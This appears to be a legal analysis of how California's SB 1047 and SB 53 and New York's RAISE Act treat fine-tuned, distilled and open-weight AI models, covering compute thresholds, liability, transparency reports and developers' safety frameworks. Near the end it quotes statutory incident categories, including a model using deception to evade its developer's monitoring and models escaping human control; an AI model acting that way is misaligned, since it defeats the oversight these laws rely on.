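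A developer that had taken reasonable care did not breach the care duties, even if a disaster followed. The bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. All four concern the developer's own conduct, and none covers how much a modifier had changed the model. The comparison with other developers' protocols could have been awkward for a company with open weights, because the developers of similarly powerful models might mostly be companies that kept their weights closed and could monitor every user.

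Only the attorney general could sue under the bill for breach of these duties. Fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing used to train the covered model, rising to 30 percent for a later one. The text required harm or an imminent threat only for fines, though Brookings describes the attorney general as unable to sue before critical harm was imminent. For other violations, a court could still issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, which is also how Zvi reads the bill.

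A developer might have to pay more than the percentages, because the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill set no upper limit on either. Ordinary negligence law also continued to apply.

The original developer could not use its contracts to pass this liability on. The bill voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or that shifted it to someone else in return for access to the developer's products. A licence term requiring modifiers to reimburse the original developer for SB 1047 penalties would therefore have been void. A licence could still forbid particular changes or uses, because the clause covered only liability. This gave developers a reason to write more restrictive licences, which Williams and colleagues also expect when the law makes original developers responsible for other people's changes.

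### Who would have owed what in Cases A and C

In Case A, the employer had no duties under SB 1047. The vendor, as original developer, had every duty in the table because the tuned model ran on its machines and was under its control. It had to protect the model from theft, report safety incidents that affected it, and be able to shut it down.

Even a vendor with thousands of customers fine-tuning its model would not have had to repeat the full compliance process for each one. The bill required a pre-release assessment of the covered model, not of each derivative, and a vendor that had filed a statement of compliance for the base model would not have needed to file another for a derivative. The vendor could probably have met its other duties by testing what fine-tuning can do to the base model in general, then screening customers' data and checking tuned models for dangerous abilities.

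None of these duties concerned how the tool ranked applicants. If it ranked them unfairly, the harm to them would have been serious, but far short of a critical harm.

When fine-tuning produced a new covered model, SB 1047 treated the modifier as that model's developer. The fine-tuning counted as the new model's initial training, so the modifier needed a safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down before starting. The modifier then had to test the finished model, hire auditors, file statements of compliance and answer for other people's derivatives of it.

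Before publishing its weights, the original developer still had to address the possibility that someone would use them to create another covered model in a dangerous way, which fairly describes Case C. If it had ignored that risk and a disaster followed, the attorney general could have argued that its release materially enabled the harm. But it had no continuing duty to supervise the new model unless a court held that the model was also a derivative.

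At $2.50 per chip-hour, the largest possible fines would have been as follows.

| Company | Computing cost | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, vendor | $521 million | $52 million | $156 million |
| Case C, original developer | $347 million | $35 million | $104 million |
| Case C, modifier, if only its own computing counts | $69 million | $7 million | $21 million |
| Case C, modifier, if all the computing counts | $417 million | $42 million | $125 million |

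The modifier appears twice because the bill did not say whether, for a fine-tuned model, the computing "used to train the covered model" included the computing used to train the base model. Including it changes the maximum fine by a factor of six.

### The dispute over open weights

Critics mainly argued that a developer cannot know what other people will do with its model. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with whoever misused the model. She thought this would make developers "pull back and act defensively". In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer cannot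 guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Ng concluded that legislators should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

Open-source groups made similar comparisons. The research lab Answer.AI, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), likened a model to a web browser. Mozilla (2024), in a joint letter with Hugging Face and the open-model research group EleutherAI, gave the example of someone writing a ransom note on a word processor.

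Several critics predicted that companies would respond by keeping their weights private. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren called this "the natural response". Meta, whose open-weight Llama models had been downloaded more than 300 million times, said developers would release less if they feared being held responsible for every use of their work, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

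Supporters replied that the developer had to act before release because it could not act afterwards. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. Bengio, whose article Wiener's office helped to arrange, wrote as a lifelong supporter of open source who did not think it was good in every circumstance. Wiener described the duties as modest: large developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to reduce them, as the leading companies had already promised to do. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, told Local News Matters that technology companies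 were alarmed because they were not used to the liability that makers of other products accept.

Ng's motor argument is strongest against a law that holds the manufacturer liable for every misuse, but SB 1047 covered only catastrophic harm and required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Mozilla's letter addressed an earlier text that required "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, and the August amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable care". Even the earlier text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

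Li was right, however, that the original developer could be liable for someone else's misuse. Under the final text of SB 1047, a person who deliberately made a model dangerous with $1,000 of fine-tuning had no duties. A careless original developer could therefore have been the only party in breach, which is a stranger result than the one Li described. The attacker would still have been subject to criminal law, but the developer would probably have paid the compensation.

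The "kill switch" criticism was partly correct when Li and others made it. The July text required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model", without saying whose, but limited the duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with many AI investments, pointed this out in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, and Wiener replied nine days later that the bill was "clear" that the duty did not follow a model out of the developer's possession. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had given the same assurance in June, although its summary of the shutdown definition contained the same ambiguity. Wiener's reading was probably the better one, because even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The final text removed the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to the words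 about covered models.

Li also worried that programs people had downloaded and built on might be deleted. The June proposal would have let courts order a developer to delete a covered model and its weights. The final text mentioned only injunctions in general, and an injunction against the developer could not have erased copies on other people's computers.

Making a derivative of a covered model did not make anyone a developer under either the July or the final text of SB 1047, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Its letter was right that the definition of a derivative included copies changed without any fine-tuning. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The letter mistakenly counted at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, as over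 that threshold because their developers had used that much computing to train them from the start.

Meta raised a more lasting objection in June, telling Wiener that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats likewise described standards and evaluations as significantly underdeveloped. Wiener answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had just issued detailed draft guidance. Under the final text, developers would have had to consider such guidance and industry best practice. They could have complied without a settled test, but with less certainty about what a court would accept, particularly for modifications that no one had yet tried.

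Some of the supporters' reassurances were also inaccurate. *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to the House Democrats, said that once another developer spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, that developer, not the original one, was responsible for safety. But the final text also set a threshold in computing operations. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a $30 million run would not have reached it, so the original developer would have remained responsible. As Case C shows, the original developer would also have had to consider larger modifications before releasing the weights.

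Nobody can now establish how many companies would have stopped publishing weights under the bill. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if it passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese in a ranking he had helped devise, so the trend had begun without the bill. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in an interview for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden. Mozilla still opposed the bill after the final votes, in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024).

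Bengio acknowledged that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". The bill would have deterred some releases, and for its supporters that was part of the purpose. Supporters and critics still disagreed about how dangerous those releases would be and how much good they would do, which the amendments could not resolve. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticised the bill as too lenient and argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it has been careful. Strict liability is much closer than the bill to the rule Ng was attacking.

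### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September and gave two main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He warned that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He did not take a side on the original developer's responsibility for other people's versions.

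The message does not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open weights, or discuss whether an original developer should answer for someone else's version. Both objections still apply to modified models. In Case A, the bill would have required the vendor of a hiring tool to guard against weapons and cyberattacks, but it offered nothing to an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected. The warning about smaller models could apply to the distilled model in Case D, which the bill would not have required anyone to test.

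Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. He also accepted that the state might need to act without Congress, as long as it relied on evidence. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also used the amount of computing used in training to determine which models it covered.

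## Counting compute to find the frontier developer under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no equivalent of SB 1047's covered model derivative. Both laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing that went into it and put duties on the person who trained it with that much computing. A modifier therefore needs to know whether another company's earlier computing counts towards its own total, and the wording can be read either way.

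New York adopted this wording only after its legislature had passed a different version in June 2025. That bill combined the operations threshold with the $100 million cost test that the final act dropped, and it also covered some distilled models. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on "chapter amendments", a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature then amends it with a second bill.

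The second bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with California's definitions, almost word for word. It kept some of New York's own limits, exempting accredited colleges and universities doing academic research and covering only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### The shared definitions

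| Term | Meaning in both laws |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | A model with broad training data, designed for general output, that people can adapt to many different tasks |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Frontier developer | A person who trained, or began training, a frontier model and who used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing to train it |
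| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year |

Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the total number of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but SB 53's only compute threshold is 10^26 operations.

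Compute that a company plans to use counts as well as compute it has already used. A company that starts a training run planned to take 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, even though no frontier model exists yet. The laws can therefore apply during training, when the company may already be using an early version of the model internally.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a system in which one group of machines generates the model's attempts at coding problems and a separate group adjusts the weights. A company should probably count both, even though only the second group changes the model, because the rule counts computing "for" reinforcement learning and the attempts are a necessary part of that. Neither law mentions abandoned runs or the computing used to create artificial training data. These questions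 matter for a company close to the threshold, such as one at 9 × 10^25 operations, but not for one well below it.

### Two ways to count a modifier's computing

A frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute. But the counting rule includes "the original training run" without saying whose. If one company modifies a base model that another trained, the first phrase suggests that the modifier counts only the compute it used itself, while the second suggests that it also counts the compute used to train the base model.

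In Case A, the employer tunes a closed model to rank job applicants. On the own-compute reading, it has used 10^21 operations, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. On the inherited-compute reading, the base model's 3 × 10^26 operations also count, so the employer is at three times the threshold and would become a frontier developer by spending $1,700.

The employer could object that the vendor's machines did the training. That might not help, because the definition also covers a person who "initiated the training", and the employer started the tuning job.

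*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, argued for the own-compute reading shortly before the bill passed. It stressed that "that person (not someone else)" must use the 10^26 operations, and concluded that companies fine-tuning someone else's model had no obligations. A commenter replied that the bill did not say so, quoted the counting rule, and asked why the original training run would not count for someone who fine-tunes a model. The question is fair, and the post reaches its confident conclusion without addressing it.

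### The text

The best argument for inherited compute is that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model. A frontier developer must use as much computing as would meet the "technical specifications" in the frontier model definition, which includes the counting rule. If those specifications include the original training run, a modifier could arguably meet them by making any change to a model already over 10^26.

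But the cross-reference establishes how much computing is needed, and the person must still have used it. A company that downloads weights benefits from the computing behind them, but it has not used that computing to train anything, in the ordinary sense of the words.

The own-compute reading also gives the counting rule a sensible purpose. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then applies reinforcement learning with another 2 × 10^25. Without the rule, the developer could argue that these were two models, each below the threshold. With the rule, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The phrase "the developer applies" fits this situation well, since one developer does both stages.

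On the inherited-compute reading, by contrast, the words "the person has used" add almost nothing, because anyone who trained a frontier model, even slightly, would satisfy them automatically. The wording would not be entirely redundant, since "or intends to use" is still needed for a run in progress. But if the drafters had only wanted to cover unfinished runs, they could have said so more simply.

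The own-compute reading also has a weakness, because it requires a court to read "the original training run" as the developer's own original run, which the legislature didn't write. "Preceding foundation model" could easily describe a model made by somebody else.

### What the legislature and later commentators said

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the near-final bill on 11 September 2025. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". This paraphrase is looser than the statute, since a company can have access to that much compute without using it. But it still describes a company with enormous resources of its own, which the employer in Case A is not.

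The committee also listed the changes made since it had last approved the bill, and presented them as narrowing it in response to opponents. They included removing audits, raising the revenue threshold and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. If the same bill had also brought in every business that fine-tunes a large model, the committee or the opponents would probably have noticed and said so. But silence is weaker evidence than a direct statement, and the committee's summary leaves out the counting rule and does not discuss inherited compute.

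Law firms and policy groups mostly repeat the rule without addressing whose computing it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum refers to "cumulative compute" from initial training and later modifications. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts modifications "applied to the model" but omits the words "the developer", which makes the rule sound broader than it is.

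Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* comes closest to the inherited-compute reading. The law firm advises companies to catalogue every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative computing for each. A company that followed this advice literally would add the base model's operations to its own. But the guide does not discuss the words "the person has used". A lawyer could also sensibly recommend recording the larger figure even if the smaller one is probably the one that counts, so the advice is weak evidence of how a court would rule.

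Neither California nor New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, appears to have issued guidance that settles the question, so a court would have to rely mainly on the text and the consequences of each reading.

In ordinary cases, the consequences strongly favour counting only a company's own compute. Out of Control cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. On the inherited-compute reading, a bank or supermarket chain among them would become a large frontier developer by tuning a frontier model on its customer-service records, unless the result was too specialised to be a foundation model. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from a model whose weights it had never seen. It might not be able to tell whether the law applied, because a vendor need not publish how many operations went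 into the base model.

A court that wanted to count inherited compute could try to avoid this result through the word "material". The counting rule lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", which suggests that only substantial changes matter. Perhaps someone who makes a trivial change has not trained a new frontier model, while someone who spends $100 million on modifications has. This compromise would probably give more sensible results than either of the main readings, but it requires a boundary between trivial and material changes, and the laws give no number for one. SB 1047 had such a number, and legislators who had worked on that bill would have known how to include one.

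The own-compute reading is stronger. It is very likely right for a company in the employer's position and probably right in general. It is least certain when the modifier has done a large share of the training itself.

### Applying the readings to Cases A, B and C

These results assume that each finished model is a foundation model.

| Case | Modifier's own operations | Operations including the base | Frontier developers if only own compute counts | Frontier developers if compute is inherited |
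|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^21 | 3 × 10^26 | Vendor | Vendor and employer |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Nobody | Modifier |
| C | 4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Original developer | Original developer and modifier |

In Case C, the original developer is a frontier developer on any reading. If only the modifier's own computing counts, the modifier could perform another 6 × 10^25 operations on the model, costing about $104 million, before reaching the threshold. SB 1047 would have made the modifier a developer with a full set of duties. On the stronger reading of SB 53, the modifier has no duties, although the original developer still has duties for the base model.

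Case B is harder because the own-compute reading leaves nobody responsible. The original developer used 5 × 10^25 operations and never intended to use more. The inherited-compute reading would not raise that total, because it only adds earlier computing to a modifier's total. The modifier itself used 6 × 10^25 operations, so the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26. If the counting rule applies to the model as a whole, it is a frontier model, but under the own-compute reading it has no frontier developer. Both laws put their duties on developers, so nobody would have to publish anything about it.

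A regulator could make a reasonable case that the modifier is the frontier developer, because the model became a frontier model only when the modifier's training pushed its total compute past 10^26 operations. The objection about supermarkets doesn't apply here, since a company that can spend $104 million on computing can also afford to write a transparency report. The legislature presumably wanted someone to be responsible for every model above the threshold.

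The wording is the same for a supermarket and for the modifier in Case B, so a court could not count inherited compute for one and ignore it for the other unless it adopted something like the materiality compromise. The better view is still that the modifier is not a frontier developer, but relying on that view without advice would be a real legal risk.

The gap also gives companies a reason to start from an open-weight model. A company that trains from scratch with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but one that starts from a model someone else trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can reach the same total without falling under either law, and it saves about $87 million in computing. The saving is probably the greater attraction, but if the danger depends on the finished model, the legal effect is the opposite of what one would want.

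Later work could make the modifier in Case B a frontier developer on either reading. If it improves its own model with another 5 × 10^25 operations, it will have used 1.1 × 10^26 itself. It becomes a frontier developer when it starts the second round, provided it intends to use that much compute. If it instead starts again from the original base model, the first round probably doesn't count, because that work is not part of the new model.

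New York's RAISE Act defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53 doesn't define the term. If the two companies in Case B had planned the whole project together, New York could treat them as one person that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A joint training plan would count as acting in concert, but downloading published weights normally would not. A commercial licence might or might not, depending on how closely the companies cooperated.

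### A real example: Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's Composer models resemble Case B in their proportions but are much smaller. Synopticon Research estimates that Moonshot used about 3.84 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, based on 32 billion weights in use at a time, 15 trillion tokens, and eight operations per weight per token. The usual factor is six, which would give 2.9 × 10^24, so the estimate is, if anything, a little high for that stage.

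Synopticon Research puts Cursor's own work on Composer 2 at 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Cursor said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing, according to eWeek. If the base took 3.84 × 10^24 operations, the total is about 1.5 × 10^25 and Cursor's share is about 1.2 × 10^25, which is within Synopticon's range. Including Moonshot's part, Composer 2 therefore took roughly 14 to 19 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

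Composer 2.5 is larger. If Cursor did 85 percent of the computing and the base is the remaining 15 percent, then

total = 3.84 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25,

of which Cursor's share is about 2.2 × 10^25. The base may be larger than this calculation assumes, because a chart on Cursor's *Composer* page lists the earlier Kimi K2 separately from Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2's training took about as much again, the total doubles to about 5.1 × 10^25, which is still only half the threshold.

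So neither model seems to have made Cursor a frontier developer under either reading. For Composer 2.5 to reach 10^26 operations in total, training the base model would have to have taken 1.5 × 10^25, about four times the estimate. The figures are unofficial, but an error that large seems unlikely.

Cursor's next model may not inherit any compute from an earlier developer. In *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the new model would take at least 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The only question about who developed it would be which partner trained it. The example suggests that Case B may be a fairly brief stage for successful companies, since a modifier that can afford $100 million of further training may soon want its own base model.

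### Models that are too narrow to count

A model that passes 10^26 operations is a frontier model only if it is also a foundation model. To be a foundation model, it must meet all three parts of the definition: it was trained on broad data, it was designed for general output, and it can be adapted to many different tasks. A weather model would not qualify, however much compute it used.

Modified models are harder to classify because they usually start out general and become more specialised. The employer's model in Case A inherits what the base learned from broad data, and someone could probably still adapt it to other tasks. But the employer designed it to rank job applicants, which does not seem to fit "generality of output". If the definition depends on the purpose of the modified version, the model is not a foundation model, and the employer is not a frontier developer even if the vendor's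 compute counts toward its total.

That gives the employer a second defence, but a less reliable one than the own-compute reading. A company could tune a model lightly for one purpose and leave nearly all its general abilities intact. If stating a narrow purpose were enough, a developer could take a dangerous general model outside the law by calling it an accounting assistant. A court would probably want evidence that training had narrowed the model, or at least that its developer sold and tested it for one kind of work.

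Composer 2 is a borderline case. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes it as "specializing entirely on coding ability". But it can also search the web, answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs, and software itself covers a wide range of tasks. One of the catastrophic risks in both laws is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Excluding coding models would leave out some of the models most able to do that. A large coding model should therefore probably count as a foundation model, though a company could argue otherwise.

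### The $500 million line

The revenue test matters only for frontier developers. A retailer with $10 billion in sales is not a large frontier developer if it has never trained a frontier model. A start-up with little revenue that trains one is a frontier developer, but its duties are lighter than those of a large frontier developer.

The figure includes a company's gross revenue from all sources, even those unrelated to AI, and the revenue of its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A laboratory with $50 million in sales is therefore large if its parent company takes in $1 billion. Revenue is measured over the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million during 2026 moves into the higher category on 1 January 2027.

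The definitions add affiliates' revenue but do not mention their computing. If the two companies in Case B were subsidiaries of the same parent, their revenue would count together, but neither would have used 10^26 operations on its own. A court might hesitate to add their operations together, because the legislature mentioned affiliates in one definition and left them out of the other.

This probably wouldn't work as a way to avoid the laws if the parent had planned both runs. The parent is also a person, and if it ordered and paid for all the training, it arguably "initiated the training" and used the computing itself. In New York, the companies would also look very much like a group acting in concert. The arrangement is more likely to succeed when two affiliates actually operate independently.

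SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which Cursor (2026) announced as complete on 14 August, shows that an affiliate's revenue counts toward a developer's total but its compute does not. SpaceX is now Cursor's affiliate and has revenue far above $500 million, so Cursor will be a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model, whatever its own sales are. But the computing operations SpaceX uses to train a separate model do not count as Cursor's. Cursor also said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. That access would be enough to make Cursor a frontier developer under the Assembly committee's paraphrase, but under the statute Cursor must use the chips, or intend to, for a large enough training run.

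Neither law specifies how the revenue test applies when a company is sold partway through a year. A frontier developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had enough revenue in the preceding year, and SpaceX and Cursor were not affiliates in 2025. The more natural reading is that the test includes the preceding year's revenue of the developer's current affiliates, even if they were not affiliates then. On that reading, a small frontier developer could become a large one on the day a big company buys it.

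The privacy committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 16 July, proposed a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and by September the legislature had raised it to $500 million. *Out of Control* objected that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a small company trained it, which is hard to dispute. The threshold makes more sense as a judgement about which companies can afford the paperwork. The legislature's findings acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation might then be necessary.

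### The working group's reasoning and how the definitions can change

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group of experts to advise on frontier AI policy. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025, and the privacy committee quoted its discussion of thresholds at length.

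The working group compared thresholds by how early a developer can apply them, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. It concluded that no single measure was adequate for every policy. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The Act also lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as the size of the model and its data, the cost and energy used in training, test results, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model. A scientific panel can also warn the regulator about models below the threshold.

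Compute does well on the working group's criteria because a developer can plan and measure its own run in advance. Much of this advantage disappears if a modifier must also count the original developer's run, especially when that developer has kept the figure secret. The group's comparison therefore gives some support to the reading that counts only a company's own compute, although the passages quoted by the committee do not address modified models. Compute does less well on verification, because outsiders usually cannot check how much a company used, and splitting the total between two companies makes checking harder.

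The group also recommended a way to update the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measures. The July version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general do this by regulation from 2027. The attorney general would have had to consider whether companies could tell before training that the rules would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify it. The final law dropped this power and instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The department may recommend updates, as the National Law Review notes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

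The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider standards from other jurisdictions and consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It may suggest criteria based on what a model can do, which would be a larger change than raising or lowering the 10^26 threshold. It could also recommend resolving Case B with a much smaller amendment stating whether a modifier counts the original developer's compute.

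From 1 January 2028, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act. The department can also issue regulations under the act, and MultiState notes that these may add reporting requirements. A regulation explaining how to count operations might well be valid. One that made every fine-tuner of a large model a frontier developer would be easier to challenge, because the act requires a frontier developer to have used the computing power. If California amended its definition and New York did not, the two states would again have different tests for the same modified model.

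## Duties after a frontier model is modified or sold

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act continue to apply after a frontier developer releases a model. Both laws require, in nearly the same words, that the developer publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. They are less clear about what happens when a customer changes the model or the developer sells it.

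The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the basic report to give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A developer can include all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release.

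### When a developer's own changes require a new report

Neither California's law nor New York's defines "substantially modified". Instead, each requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how the developer decides when a modified model needs a new report. New York's law requires the framework's descriptions to be "in detail", a phrase that California's lacks.

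A company's framework probably doesn't settle what counts as a "substantially modified" version, even if the company writes itself a lenient test. Smaller frontier developers must also report on such versions and need not have a framework, so the phrase must have some meaning of its own. The contents of the report suggest part of that meaning. If the published report lists only text output and the new version also produces video, the report is out of date. The wording of the frameworks still matters, because an attorney general could more easily prove that a company ignored its own test than that it misjudged an undefined phrase.

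Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has the clearest test for when a modified model needs a full new assessment of dangerous capabilities. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version is substantially modified, and needs the new assessment, if it meets two conditions: it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To check the first condition, Google compares versions after each round of later training by size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. To check the second, it may run a lighter version of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

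Google's test concerns what the model can do, so a version that is no more capable than the last but refuses fewer dangerous requests would not meet the first condition, even though it could be considerably more dangerous to release. This gap matters because further training can weaken safeguards by accident, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its SB 53 framework, commits OpenAI to updating a model's report when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident. The framework never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Its test is broader than Google's and would probably cover weakened safeguards. But OpenAI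 makes the commitment only for models subject to the European Union's AI Act, and ties the update to completing a risk assessment, whereas SB 53 ties the report to deployment.

OpenAI's closest thing to a general rule is a passage on "light touch" evaluations. The company may run these when it releases an updated model, or when it thinks a model's risks have changed, to decide whether the report needs an update. The passage gives no standard for making that decision. California's attorney general could argue that the framework omits something SB 53 requires. OpenAI could reply that the law requires only a description of its approach, and that case-by-case judgement is an approach. That reply would be weaker in New York, where the law requires a description "in detail".

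Compliance can depend on how a framework is worded, as one early dispute shows. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. California's Department of Justice would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI published its separate legal framework on 28 May 2026.

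In December 2025, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is its SB 53 document, and proposed that federal law require companies to update system cards for substantially modified models. Anthropic itself publishes system cards even for fairly modest upgrades. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers the model's risks while stating that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's larger models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are minor releases by their numbering, also have a system card. Anthropic may not have thought the law required either document, but a company that reports on every named release rarely has to decide whether a modification was substantial. The decision is harder when a company updates a model without changing its name.

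### Releasing a model for others to modify

Both laws define "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to a third party for use, copying, "modification" or combination with other software. A developer therefore deploys a new model when it offers the model through a fine-tuning service or publishes its weights. It must publish its report by then, even if no customer has yet changed the model.

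If a developer has already released a model through a chat product and opens it to fine-tuning six months later, the developer probably doesn't need a second report, because the model is neither new nor modified. It would be wise to check that the stated uses and restrictions are still accurate, and a large frontier developer would also have to follow any provisions in its framework on new forms of access.

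The definition excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This exception fits contractors and outside testers, who work on the developer's model for the developer's purposes. A vendor might argue that it also exempts a fine-tuning service because the customers are "developing" the model, but that reading would make the word "modification" almost redundant.

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" more broadly, to include the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing. Under the final text, a company that modifies its model and uses it only internally does not have to provide a transparency report. A large frontier developer's framework must still cover the risks of internal use, and the developer must send the state regular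 summaries of any assessments of those risks.

### Incidents involving a customer's copy

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" that pertains to one of their frontier models. There are four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, the model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
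4. a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

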